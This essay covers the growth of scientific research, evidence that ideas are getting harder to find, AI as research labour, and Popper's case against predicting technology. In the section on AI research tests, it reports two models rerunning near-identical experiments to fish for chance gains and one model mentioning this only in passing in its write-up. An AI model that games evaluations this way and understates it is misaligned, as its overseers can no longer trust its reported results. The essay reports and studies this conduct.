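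Two government studies tested Bush's claim that useful technology depends on basic research. They reached opposite conclusions, each of which suited the agency that sponsored it. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight (1966) traced about 700 advances that had gone into twenty weapons systems and found that less than 1 percent came from undirected basic research. The National Science Foundation's TRACES study (1968) followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, and classed about 70 percent of the key events as research with no practical aim. The findings are compatible if basic research usually takes several decades to become useful, because Hindsight mostly covered the previous twenty years or so and TRACES about fifty.

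### Price's growth curves

By this time research was large enough for people to study its growth. In a 1963 book, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, reported that the number of journals had doubled every ten to fifteen years since the early eighteenth century. Doubling every fifteen years means growing about tenfold every half century.

Price's best-known line, from *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, is that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists who ever lived are alive now. This follows from the doubling time. A career of 45 years covers three doublings, so about seven eighths of all scientists in history must have started within the last 45 years. The same would have been true in 1800 if science was already growing at that rate, so the figure does not show that the present is special. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive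 Today*, repeated the calculation using doctorates from five countries and also got 90 percent, although the number of doctorates now doubles only about every 18 years.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, tried to explain the growth as old science leading to new science. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about twelve others, so the literature should grow by one twelfth, or 8 percent, a year. But these figures don't show what causes the growth, because every citation one paper receives is a reference in another. If papers list twelve references each and the literature grows by 8 percent a year for any reason, the average paper must receive about one citation a year. The arithmetic would be the same if the growth came from governments and companies hiring more scientists.

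Price was sure that such growth had to end. Scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American workforce, and research took about the same share of national income. In a passage Pendlebury quotes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected growth to follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the 1965 paper he reported that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He expected the old pattern to break down in those countries between about 1980 and 1995, but he thought developing countries might keep the world total doubling as before.

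The physicist Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, argued that the levelling-off had come. Extending Price's line gave a million journals by 2000, but there were only about 40,000. Gastfriend objects that Goodstein's case rests mainly on American data. The number of new American doctorates did begin to level off in 1971, but China's rise kept the world total growing. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, likewise stress that the expansion Price thought unsustainable has continued. Price was about right for the United States, and in 1965 he had allowed for continued growth elsewhere.

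The number of papers has kept rising much faster than the number of journals. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases to estimate how fast the total stock of publications has grown.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

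These rates differ by a factor of two, although Price had called the growth "spectacularly regular". They don't show steady acceleration either, since the stock grew faster in the mid-nineteenth century than it has since 1952. Estimates also depend heavily on the method of counting. An earlier paper with the same title, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), counted the older works that recent papers cite, and one of its fits gave growth of 9.35 percent a year between 1928 and 2002. Scientists mostly cite recent work, so that figure is probably too high.

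Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's logistic curve and rejected it. A single exponential fits publications as a whole better, but their scores slightly favour the logistic curve in the physical and technical sciences. In every field, a series of exponentials with different rates fits far better than either. The test is only weak evidence about future growth, because a logistic curve looks exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling.

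Paper counts exaggerate how fast the research workforce is growing. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) found that the number of papers grew by 5.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2021, roughly tripling. University research spending in the 47 countries it covered also roughly tripled, but the number of university researchers only doubled.

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, 13.7 percent more than in 2014. The World Intellectual Property Organization estimates that the world spent close to $3 trillion on research and development in 2023, a little under 2 percent of world output and nearly three times as much as in 2000, after inflation. Fewer than three workers in a thousand are researchers, so the world is still far from Price's ceiling. At the 2014 to 2018 growth rate, the number of researchers would double about every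 22 years and reach 5 percent of today's workforce in about ninety years, though money or talent could run short much earlier.

### How much managers could control

A research director could choose a problem and often get it solved. Synthetic indigo is a good test of this because indigo was the most valuable natural dye and the goal was clear. The chemist Adolf von Baeyer made it in a university laboratory in 1880, and BASF bought rights to the process. BASF then took seventeen years and spent about 18 million marks before it could make indigo cheaply enough to sell. By the usual account, one crucial step became practical when a thermometer broke and the spilled mercury sped up the reaction. The accident was useful only because BASF already had chemists working on that step. The managers got the product they wanted, but they could not have set the schedule in advance.

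Other research produced results that nobody was looking for. Edison's work on recording telegraph messages led him to the phonograph, which he then left almost untouched for ten years while he worked on electric light. In the early 1930s Bell Labs asked Karl Jansky to find the source of the static that disturbed transatlantic telephone calls. He found that some of it came from the centre of the galaxy, a discovery that began radio astronomy but had no use in the telephone business.

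Success was also hard to repeat on purpose. The American chemical company Du Pont hired Wallace Carothers in 1928 to do basic research on large molecules, and the work led to nylon, which went on sale about ten years later. After the Second World War, Du Pont spent heavily on basic research, hoping to find "new nylons". The historians David Hounshell and John Smith found that it got very few.

Competitors limited the choice of problems as well. August Bernthsen, who ran BASF's main laboratory, complained that when he wanted to know what the business needed, the company sent him to read its rivals' patent applications (Homburg's notes). A laboratory also has to choose its targets long before it can sell anything. Verg and colleagues write that a new drug or farm chemical takes ten to fifteen years to develop, and ask who can tell at the start what the world will need by then.

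Duisberg responded by designing the Leverkusen works to be adaptable. His 1895 plan gave every building room to expand and let each production unit switch to related products without major rebuilding. Bayer could not decide what its chemists would discover, but this flexibility gave it considerable control over what it did with their discoveries.

Economists and historians have also questioned how much the big laboratories invented. John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman examined about sixty important twentieth-century inventions in *The Sources of Invention* (1958) and credited more than half of them mainly to individuals working without the backing of a research institution. The economist Willard Mueller found that fewer than half of 25 of Du Pont's most important new products and processes between 1920 and 1950 had originated with its own staff. Even the dye firms relied on outsiders.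 According to Homburg's notes, professors in Bonn and Berlin did research for AGFA, another dye maker, around 1880, and four of Bayer's 54 chemists in 1889 worked at universities.

These counts depend on which inventions are listed and when each is considered invented. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, made the first dry photocopy in a rented room in 1938, so xerography counts as the work of an independent inventor. More than twenty companies turned it down. A successful office copier appeared only in 1959, after work at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation with paid staff, and years of development at Haloid, a small photographic company that later became Xerox.

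## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Research spending has nearly tripled since 2000, but growth in the richest countries has not sped up. The usual explanation is that research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort, has fallen. If it falls as fast as effort rises, a country can keep adding scientists without growing any faster.

### Measuring research productivity

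The most thorough measurements come from Bloom, Jones and two colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a machine by 10 percent a year, and later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Headcounts are hard to get, so they mostly divided research spending by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of such men the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment.

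Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They treated Moore's law as constant growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 and added up the semiconductor research of about forty chip and equipment makers. By 2014 this research effort was 18 times larger than in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years. The journal version, *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), has the same figure. The factor drops to 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 on a broader definition. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, mainly because Intel was a new firm in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

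| | Period | Effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
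| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The crop figures include only research on the seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the fall smaller for every crop except cotton, where it becomes a rise of 1.3 percent a year.

The medical figures are the least reliable. Bloom and colleagues had no data on spending by disease, so they measured effort by the number of published clinical trials. By this measure, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per cancer trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But research productivity for cancer had been rising until the mid-1980s, and it fell by a factor of only 1.2 over the whole period if effort is measured by all publications instead of trials alone.

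Evidence from single products could also mislead in another way. If each technology runs into diminishing returns but people keep inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam, research productivity could fall for each technology and still hold steady for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues checked this using total factor productivity and found an even larger fall in research productivity, by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. They also found falls at more than 85 percent of the American companies they sampled, though they trust those data less.

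"Harder" here mostly means harder per percentage point of improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* includes a comment questioning that benchmark. The choice matters because doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of components on a chip by about three million, so each researcher in 2014 added some 160,000 times as many components per year as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their benchmark is still the right one for self-reinforcing growth, because the dispute is about whether the percentage rate can hold or rise.

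### The American slowdown after 1970

Growth in the United States has slowed despite rising research effort. The economist Robert Gordon documented the slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), and Roots of Progress summarises his figures. Output per hour of work grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the earlier rate would multiply output per hour by four and the later rate by 2.2. Total factor productivity grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970. Since then it has grown by only about 0.5 percent a year, except between 1994 and 2004, when it grew faster.

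Some economists suspect that the slowdown is partly a measurement error. GDP leaves out the benefit people get from free services such as Wikipedia and online search, and it can shrink when such services replace something people used to buy. Gordon replies that GDP has always missed such benefits. Radio and television broadcasts were free, and a dose of penicillin cost far less than the life it saved was worth. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the benefits GDP misses have grown.

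The economist Chad Syverson tested this for the further slowdown that began around 2004. Estimates of the internet's uncounted benefits came to less than a tenth of the missing output, which ran to trillions of dollars. He also found that countries with more digital technology had not slowed down more than others. These findings have little bearing on the 1970s and 1980s, but free online services can't explain weak growth in decades when hardly anyone had them.

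Slow growth is still an imperfect sign that ideas have become scarce. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress lists stalled technologies, including nuclear power, which levelled off at about 20 percent of American electricity, and the supersonic Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003. Engineers knew how to build both. Cost, regulation and public opposition can hold back productivity even when research is going well.

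The finding that research productivity has fallen hardly depends on the outcome of this dispute. Research productivity for the whole economy fell 41-fold because research effort rose 23-fold and growth slowed by a factor of less than two. If better statistics eliminated Gordon's slowdown entirely, the fall would still be 23-fold.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) tried to measure new ideas directly, using citations to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that later authors who cite a discovery also cite the work before it if the discovery builds on that work, but stop citing the earlier work if the discovery replaces it.

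Their index averages a score over every later paper that cites a new work or anything in its reference list. A later paper counts +1 if it cites only the new work, −1 if it cites both the new work and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the older works. If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite both and two cite only the older works, the new work scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and that the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. However, they also found that the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, while the number of other works grew.

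Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) then challenged the data. They reported that the databases contained many works with no listed references, which automatically get the maximum score of 1 because they have no predecessors for anyone to cite. They also reported that many of these papers did have references, which the database had failed to capture, and that these gaps were more common in older records. The problem wasn't visible in the charts because the plotting software left out the bar at exactly 1.

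A small number of these records can greatly distort the average, because real scores are close to zero. Suppose the true average stays at 0.02, but 30 percent of the early records and 5 percent of the late ones lack their references. The measured average then falls from 0.31 to 0.07, a decline of nearly 80 percent. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they removed the faulty records. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for those records. Other researchers found a similar flaw in the patent data, which began in 1976 and so made early patents seem to have fewer predecessors than they really had.

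I would put little weight on this result either way until the two groups agree on a cleaned set of records. The case that exponential progress is getting harder rests on the measurements of effort and output, which don't use the index.

### What rising difficulty does to the feedback

How fast research effort has to rise to keep growth steady depends on φ, the effect of past ideas on new ones in Jones's equation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of −2 for the whole economy, based on the work with Bloom. At that value, each doubling of technology makes a given growth rate eight times as expensive in research effort. (Kremer got a positive value, but from the growth of the whole population, which has been far slower than that of research.)

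Chips are very different by this measure. Research effort rose 18-fold over more than 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. That corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, which means past ideas helped a great deal. Research productivity in chips still fell by a factor of 18 because there were so many doublings. It fell by a factor of 41 in the economy as a whole, where past ideas seem to have provided no feedback apart from the money and people that growth made available for research.

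If the number of researchers shrinks instead of rising, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones worked this out in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), prompted by birth rates that are now below replacement in most rich countries. At about 1.5 children per woman, a population eventually shrinks by roughly 1 percent a year. Suppose the research workforce shrinks at that rate, while technology starts out growing at 1 percent. With a φ of −2 and no duplicated work, the eventual level is

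(1 + 3 × 1%/1%)^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

times the starting level, and it gets no higher however long people wait. The 3 in the formula is 1 − φ. Even in Romer's more optimistic model, where φ is 1, the ceiling is only about 2.7 times the starting level. Jones called this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

A society could raise the ceiling by moving more of its people into research. If the share of workers who do research increased from under 0.3 percent to 5 percent, the ceiling in the example would rise from 1.6 to about 3.7 times today's level. This large gain could happen only once. Birth rates might also recover, and Jones's model doesn't predict whether they will. It shows that if they don't, and if only people can do research, the self-reinforcing process ends even without a war, shortage or policy failure.

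### A physical limit on steady growth

Growth also can't continue at its present rate forever, even if ideas stay easy to find. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in *This Can't Go On* (2021). At 2 percent growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Unless people had left the galaxy by then, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

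Matter still limits economic value, although value can grow without using more matter. A better song or program uses no more matter than a bad one, and people in rich countries already spend much of their income on services. But somebody has to enjoy the song, and a given amount of matter can hold only so many minds with so many experiences. Slower growth would only delay reaching the limit. At 1 percent a year, growth by the same multiple takes about 16,400 years, which is still short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

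Energy sets a much earlier limit, but only on energy use. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives roughly 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 460 years. Energy use per person in the United States has been flat or falling since around 1970 while income kept rising, so this calculation is not a forecast for income.

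Karnofsky's arithmetic shows that growth cannot continue for the next ten thousand years as it has for the last two hundred. It does not show whether growth will fade, collapse or speed up first, though speeding up would only bring the limit closer.

### AI as research labour

Jones's ceiling depends on people doing all the research. Software that does research could remove that ceiling, because a company can copy a program in minutes, while raising and training a human researcher takes decades. The number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it can buy.

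AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming jobs by themselves. Of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so the increase may not come entirely from better capability.

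Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Even if agents instantly did 46 percent of the work on a project and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would still take 54 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85 times. Agents would have to do 90 percent of the work to make the project ten times faster, and 99 percent to make it a hundred times faster.

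OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents at about the lower end of this range. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep them. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

A harder test is whether AI can do a whole research project, including choosing what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, run by the research group Epoch AI. The group picked a training method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two leading models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet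 access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. At equal running time, it achieved 15 percent. It also seems to have adapted known techniques rather than found a new one. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Someone has to check such work closely, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

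Two newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original. This suggests that implementing the idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with it. The test covered only one innovation, though, and its human inventors had presumably succeeded after many other groups tried something similar and failed. Owen and Bye also stress that models are improving quickly, with recent ones scoring far better than models would have a year earlier.

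Tests from the following month gave mixed results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR). Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

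### Slow tasks as bottlenecks

Even if AI becomes excellent at most research tasks, several economists expect growth to rise slowly, because the remaining tasks would hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix at once, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970 would have predicted that American growth would continue at 2 percent, had they known how cheap computing would become.

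Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Their model depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite. For tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, with an elasticity of σ, making them free and unlimited multiplies output by

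(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponent makes a great difference:

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At the value Jones and Tonetti use, 0.3, AI that did half of all paid work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. This is a one-off gain with everything else held fixed, so they also built a model in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In this model, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075 if machines improve as fast as they have across American business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

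Both runs use rough inputs. Jones and Tonetti got their history of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast run also begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy that had already changed by the first year.

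Critics mostly accept the logic but reject the numbers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation arrives too late even in the fastest scenario, which reaches 13 percent growth by 2040 in the version discussed there. Its author expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. No large economy has sustained growth much above 10 percent, and those that reached 10 percent were copying technology from richer countries.

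The history of computing partly supports the economists. Computers took over arithmetic and filing, and people moved to the tasks that remained. An AI that could do all the remaining tasks would break that pattern, and Jones agrees that growth could then explode. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that still need people, and whether they will ever take over all of them. Greater intelligence may do little to speed up some tasks, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

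### Measurements that could decide it

National growth figures will separate the extreme forecasts but not the moderate ones. Growth of 10 or 30 percent in 2040 would be unmistakable. A rise of half a percentage point over fifty years could not be told apart from ordinary fluctuations, since productivity growth has moved by more than that from one decade to the next. In the slower run of Jones and Tonetti's model, the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks always need people.

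Measuring research itself should give an earlier answer. A laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI, give both the same computing budget, and measure the time until an outsider confirmed each result. If AI made single tasks ten times faster but whole projects only twice as fast, that would support the bottleneck view. Epoch could provide a second measure by repeating its test with each new batch of papers, because the test covers the whole process and compares models with people on the same problem.

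The elasticity is measurable too. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of the budget falls if the elasticity is below 1, and the money moves to the slow tasks. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more of the cheap task that its share rises. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. That looks like an elasticity above 1, but OpenAI attributes part of the rise to a shift towards more expensive models, and its researchers were also handing over work they used to do themselves. A proper test would track a laboratory's whole budget for several years, split into AI, other computing, equipment and staff, and compare changes in each share with changes in that input's price.

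## Arguments that future technology cannot be predicted

Economists can measure how much research it takes to raise output by 1 percent without knowing what the next ideas will be. Some philosophers argue that nobody could know what those ideas will be, however good the data. If they are right, future technology is unpredictable in principle, meaning that no method could forecast it. A weaker claim is that it is unpredictable in practice, meaning that existing methods forecast it badly. A poor record of forecasts supports only the weaker claim, so the stronger one needs a separate argument.

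### Popper's argument

The best-known one is by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" Popper meant the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as in Karl Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the book's preface at length, sets out the reasoning. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

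- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
- Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that no theory of history can predict events as physics does. In the preface, he also wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the events, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

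Popper had already criticised historicism on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that eclipse predictions had given people a false idea of what science can do. Most scientific predictions say only that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends, such as technical progress, for laws that hold everywhere, when a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

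The doomsday equation for world population failed in this way when families became smaller. But a forecaster can ask what keeps a trend going, as Moore did for computer chips in 1975. The distinction between trends and laws is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate carelessly, but it doesn't make forecasting impossible. Popper himself said that his early criticisms had shown only that historicism was a poor method.

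In Partisan Review (1959), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse pointed out that knowledge and history influence each other. Scientific knowledge changes events only once a society accepts it, which depends on the society's needs and abilities. Marcuse thought that people could observe these and project them forward. The threshing machine supports his view, since more than a century passed before the idea had the good metalwork and money it required. But needs are a better guide to which known ideas will spread than to which new ones will appear. Doctors in 1890 badly needed to see broken bones, but that need didn't point to X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen found five years later while experimenting with electricity in glass tubes.

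### Predicting an idea by having it

Popper considered the premise about knowledge convincing in itself. If people could say exactly what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it was enough to invent it.

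MacIntyre applied the argument only to radically new concepts. Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, quotes the passage in response to a speech by Bill Gates, who had predicted advances in speech recognition, tablets that read handwriting, and touch screens. These were new combinations of existing ideas, so MacIntyre's argument did not apply to them, and all three are now ordinary. As Ballor adds, people can predict that radical inventions are likely without knowing what they will be.

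A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones without knowing what it would be. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television in this way, without knowing how to build a set. Such forecasts have some basis because people choose which problems to research. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* argues that Popper gave too little weight to this, since people's efforts to achieve what they want influence what they come to know. BASF's managers could reasonably expect synthetic indigo to become cheap enough to sell eventually, although they did not know that spilled mercury would help. But people can want something and still fail to achieve it, as with attempts to make gold or perpetual-motion machines.

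A long time can pass between an idea and its use. Once the forecaster has described the wheel, they can coherently predict that their grandchildren will have carts. Chester Carlson made his first dry photocopy 21 years before there was a successful office copier, and in that time someone who knew of his work could have forecast the copier without having a new idea. Much of the technology of the next decade or two will probably rest on ideas that somebody already has, and the argument does not rule out forecasting that technology.

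Trends can help identify which ideas will become practical. According to *Not even wrong*, an essay on predicting technology, early virtual reality and pocket computers were too crude to be very useful, but Moore's law implied that they would eventually become so, whereas no foreseeable development would have made the rocket belt work. The essay also warns that a missing piece sometimes turns up unexpectedly, so the lack of a visible path is weaker evidence that a technology will fail than a visible path is that it will succeed.

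If inventors mostly combine old ideas, as in Weitzman's model, the difficulty is in predicting which combinations will be useful. The German dye chemists, for example, could list thousands of possible azo dyes before making any of them, but nobody knew which would be bright, cheap and colourfast. This was unpredictable only in practice, since chemists with a good enough theory of colour and chemical bonds could have identified many of the successful dyes in advance. Chemists now do some of this by computer.

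### Missing concepts

Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that new science brings new concepts, so earlier people could not have asked the questions that later people answered. The ancients knew swords well, but they did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had no concept of either. Nor would they have understood a statement about the half-life of a radioactive element.

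The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* describes a similar test that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used to sort inventions. Clarke asked whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would understand how a modern device works. The car passes easily because anyone can picture a carriage without a horse. Atomic fission fails because, before 1939, it would have seemed absurd that bringing two pieces of metal together could release as much energy as thousands of tons of coal. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, extended the list and suggested that people expect an invention when they can picture a good analogy for it, and are surprised when it works by invisible forces.

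Both lists are personal judgements, and they measure whether someone would understand a finished device, which is easier than predicting it. Still, they show that unfamiliar concepts are a problem for some technologies and hardly at all for others. Clarke thought an invention's consequences were often harder to foresee than the invention itself. Many people could imagine a car, but very few imagined huge car parks and drive-through restaurants, although neither required new science.

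Rescher goes too far in claiming that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. Aircraft and spacecraft were both important, and engineers had worked out the basic principles of each well before anyone flew one. His claim that a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more detailed is more convincing. Someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet high can be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and surer still that it is between 15 and 35. Similarly, a forecast that batteries will be cheaper in 2040 is much safer than a forecast of their price, which in turn is safer than a forecast of their chemistry.

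### Whether a predictor can predict itself

Popper admitted that his argument about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, but said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The book containing that proof, *The Open Universe*, was not published until 1982. In a review for the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith wrote that the book grew out of material Popper had written during the translation of an earlier book and had reached its published form by 1962.

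Suppose a computer has to announce at noon what it will print at one o'clock. It needs a description of its own present state, and it has to work out everything it will do in the next hour, including the calculation it is now doing. If it goes through these steps one by one, the calculation takes at least an hour, so the answer comes too late to be a prediction. Storing the description also changes the computer's memory, which makes the description out of date.

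A forecasting shortcut might save time, but no shortcut can work in every case. An engineer could wire a computer's printer to print the opposite of whatever the computer forecasts it will print, "yes" or "no". The forecast will then be wrong, however fast the computer calculates.

This shows that no machine can correctly predict its own behavior in every case, though it can in many. A computer can correctly forecast that it will finish a job by one o'clock, or that its next answer will be a number below 100. A faster outside computer can do better still, because it can run the same program and reach the result first.

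Popper therefore applied the argument to society as a whole. All the world's scientists and their machines form one large predictor, which includes every human forecaster. A person who foresaw someone else's discovery in full would need most of the knowledge that led to it, and society would then already have the discovery. So no society can predict all of its own future knowledge. The proof does not rule out partial forecasts or establish how much they can contain.

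### From unknown ideas to unknown history

Another objection is that the premise about knowledge is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that as soon as someone correctly states what people will know in 2050, the statement counts as present knowledge rather than future knowledge. No successful forecast could therefore be a counterexample. The essay compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This reason is true but does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

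The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have refuted historicism for "strictly logical reasons", because logic cannot show that people will discover things nobody foresaw, though experience can. Mises Wire agrees that they very probably will. Popper also made the premise conditional on human knowledge continuing to grow, which few people doubt. His argument is still strong, but it rests on experience and is not the purely logical refutation he wanted.

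The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, defends it with the example of Malthus, whom he reads as predicting mass starvation. The prediction failed because Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. McDonough adds that Marx's books may have helped to prevent the revolution they predicted, because capitalists could read them and change their ways. On this view, later discoveries can make any forecast about society false, and so can publishing the forecast.

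Publishing a forecast can also make it come true, as when chip makers planned their investments around Moore's law. And a forecast can be useful even if a discovery could upset it. Demographers are right to be fairly confident about the number of seventy-year-olds in 2050, even though a new disease or a cure for ageing could change it. Mises Wire makes a related point about Marxism. People might be able to predict the end of capitalism even if they cannot predict every important future development. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that new knowledge is likely to affect that outcome.

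Popper's conclusion also fails for many totals. Suppose 100 laboratories are working on different drugs, each with a 10 percent chance of success. Nobody can say which drugs will work, but if the projects are independent, there is about a 97 percent chance that between 4 and 16 will succeed. Insurers use the same arithmetic to estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

The arithmetic depends heavily on each drug succeeding or failing independently. If all 100 drugs rest on the same unproven theory, which has a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected number of successes could still be 10, but the actual number might be 0 or 100. A forecaster can do well at predicting the total output of a large industry whose products are largely unrelated. Totals are much harder to forecast when a single discovery can change most of them at once, as nuclear fission changed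 estimates of the energy in a kilogram of fuel.

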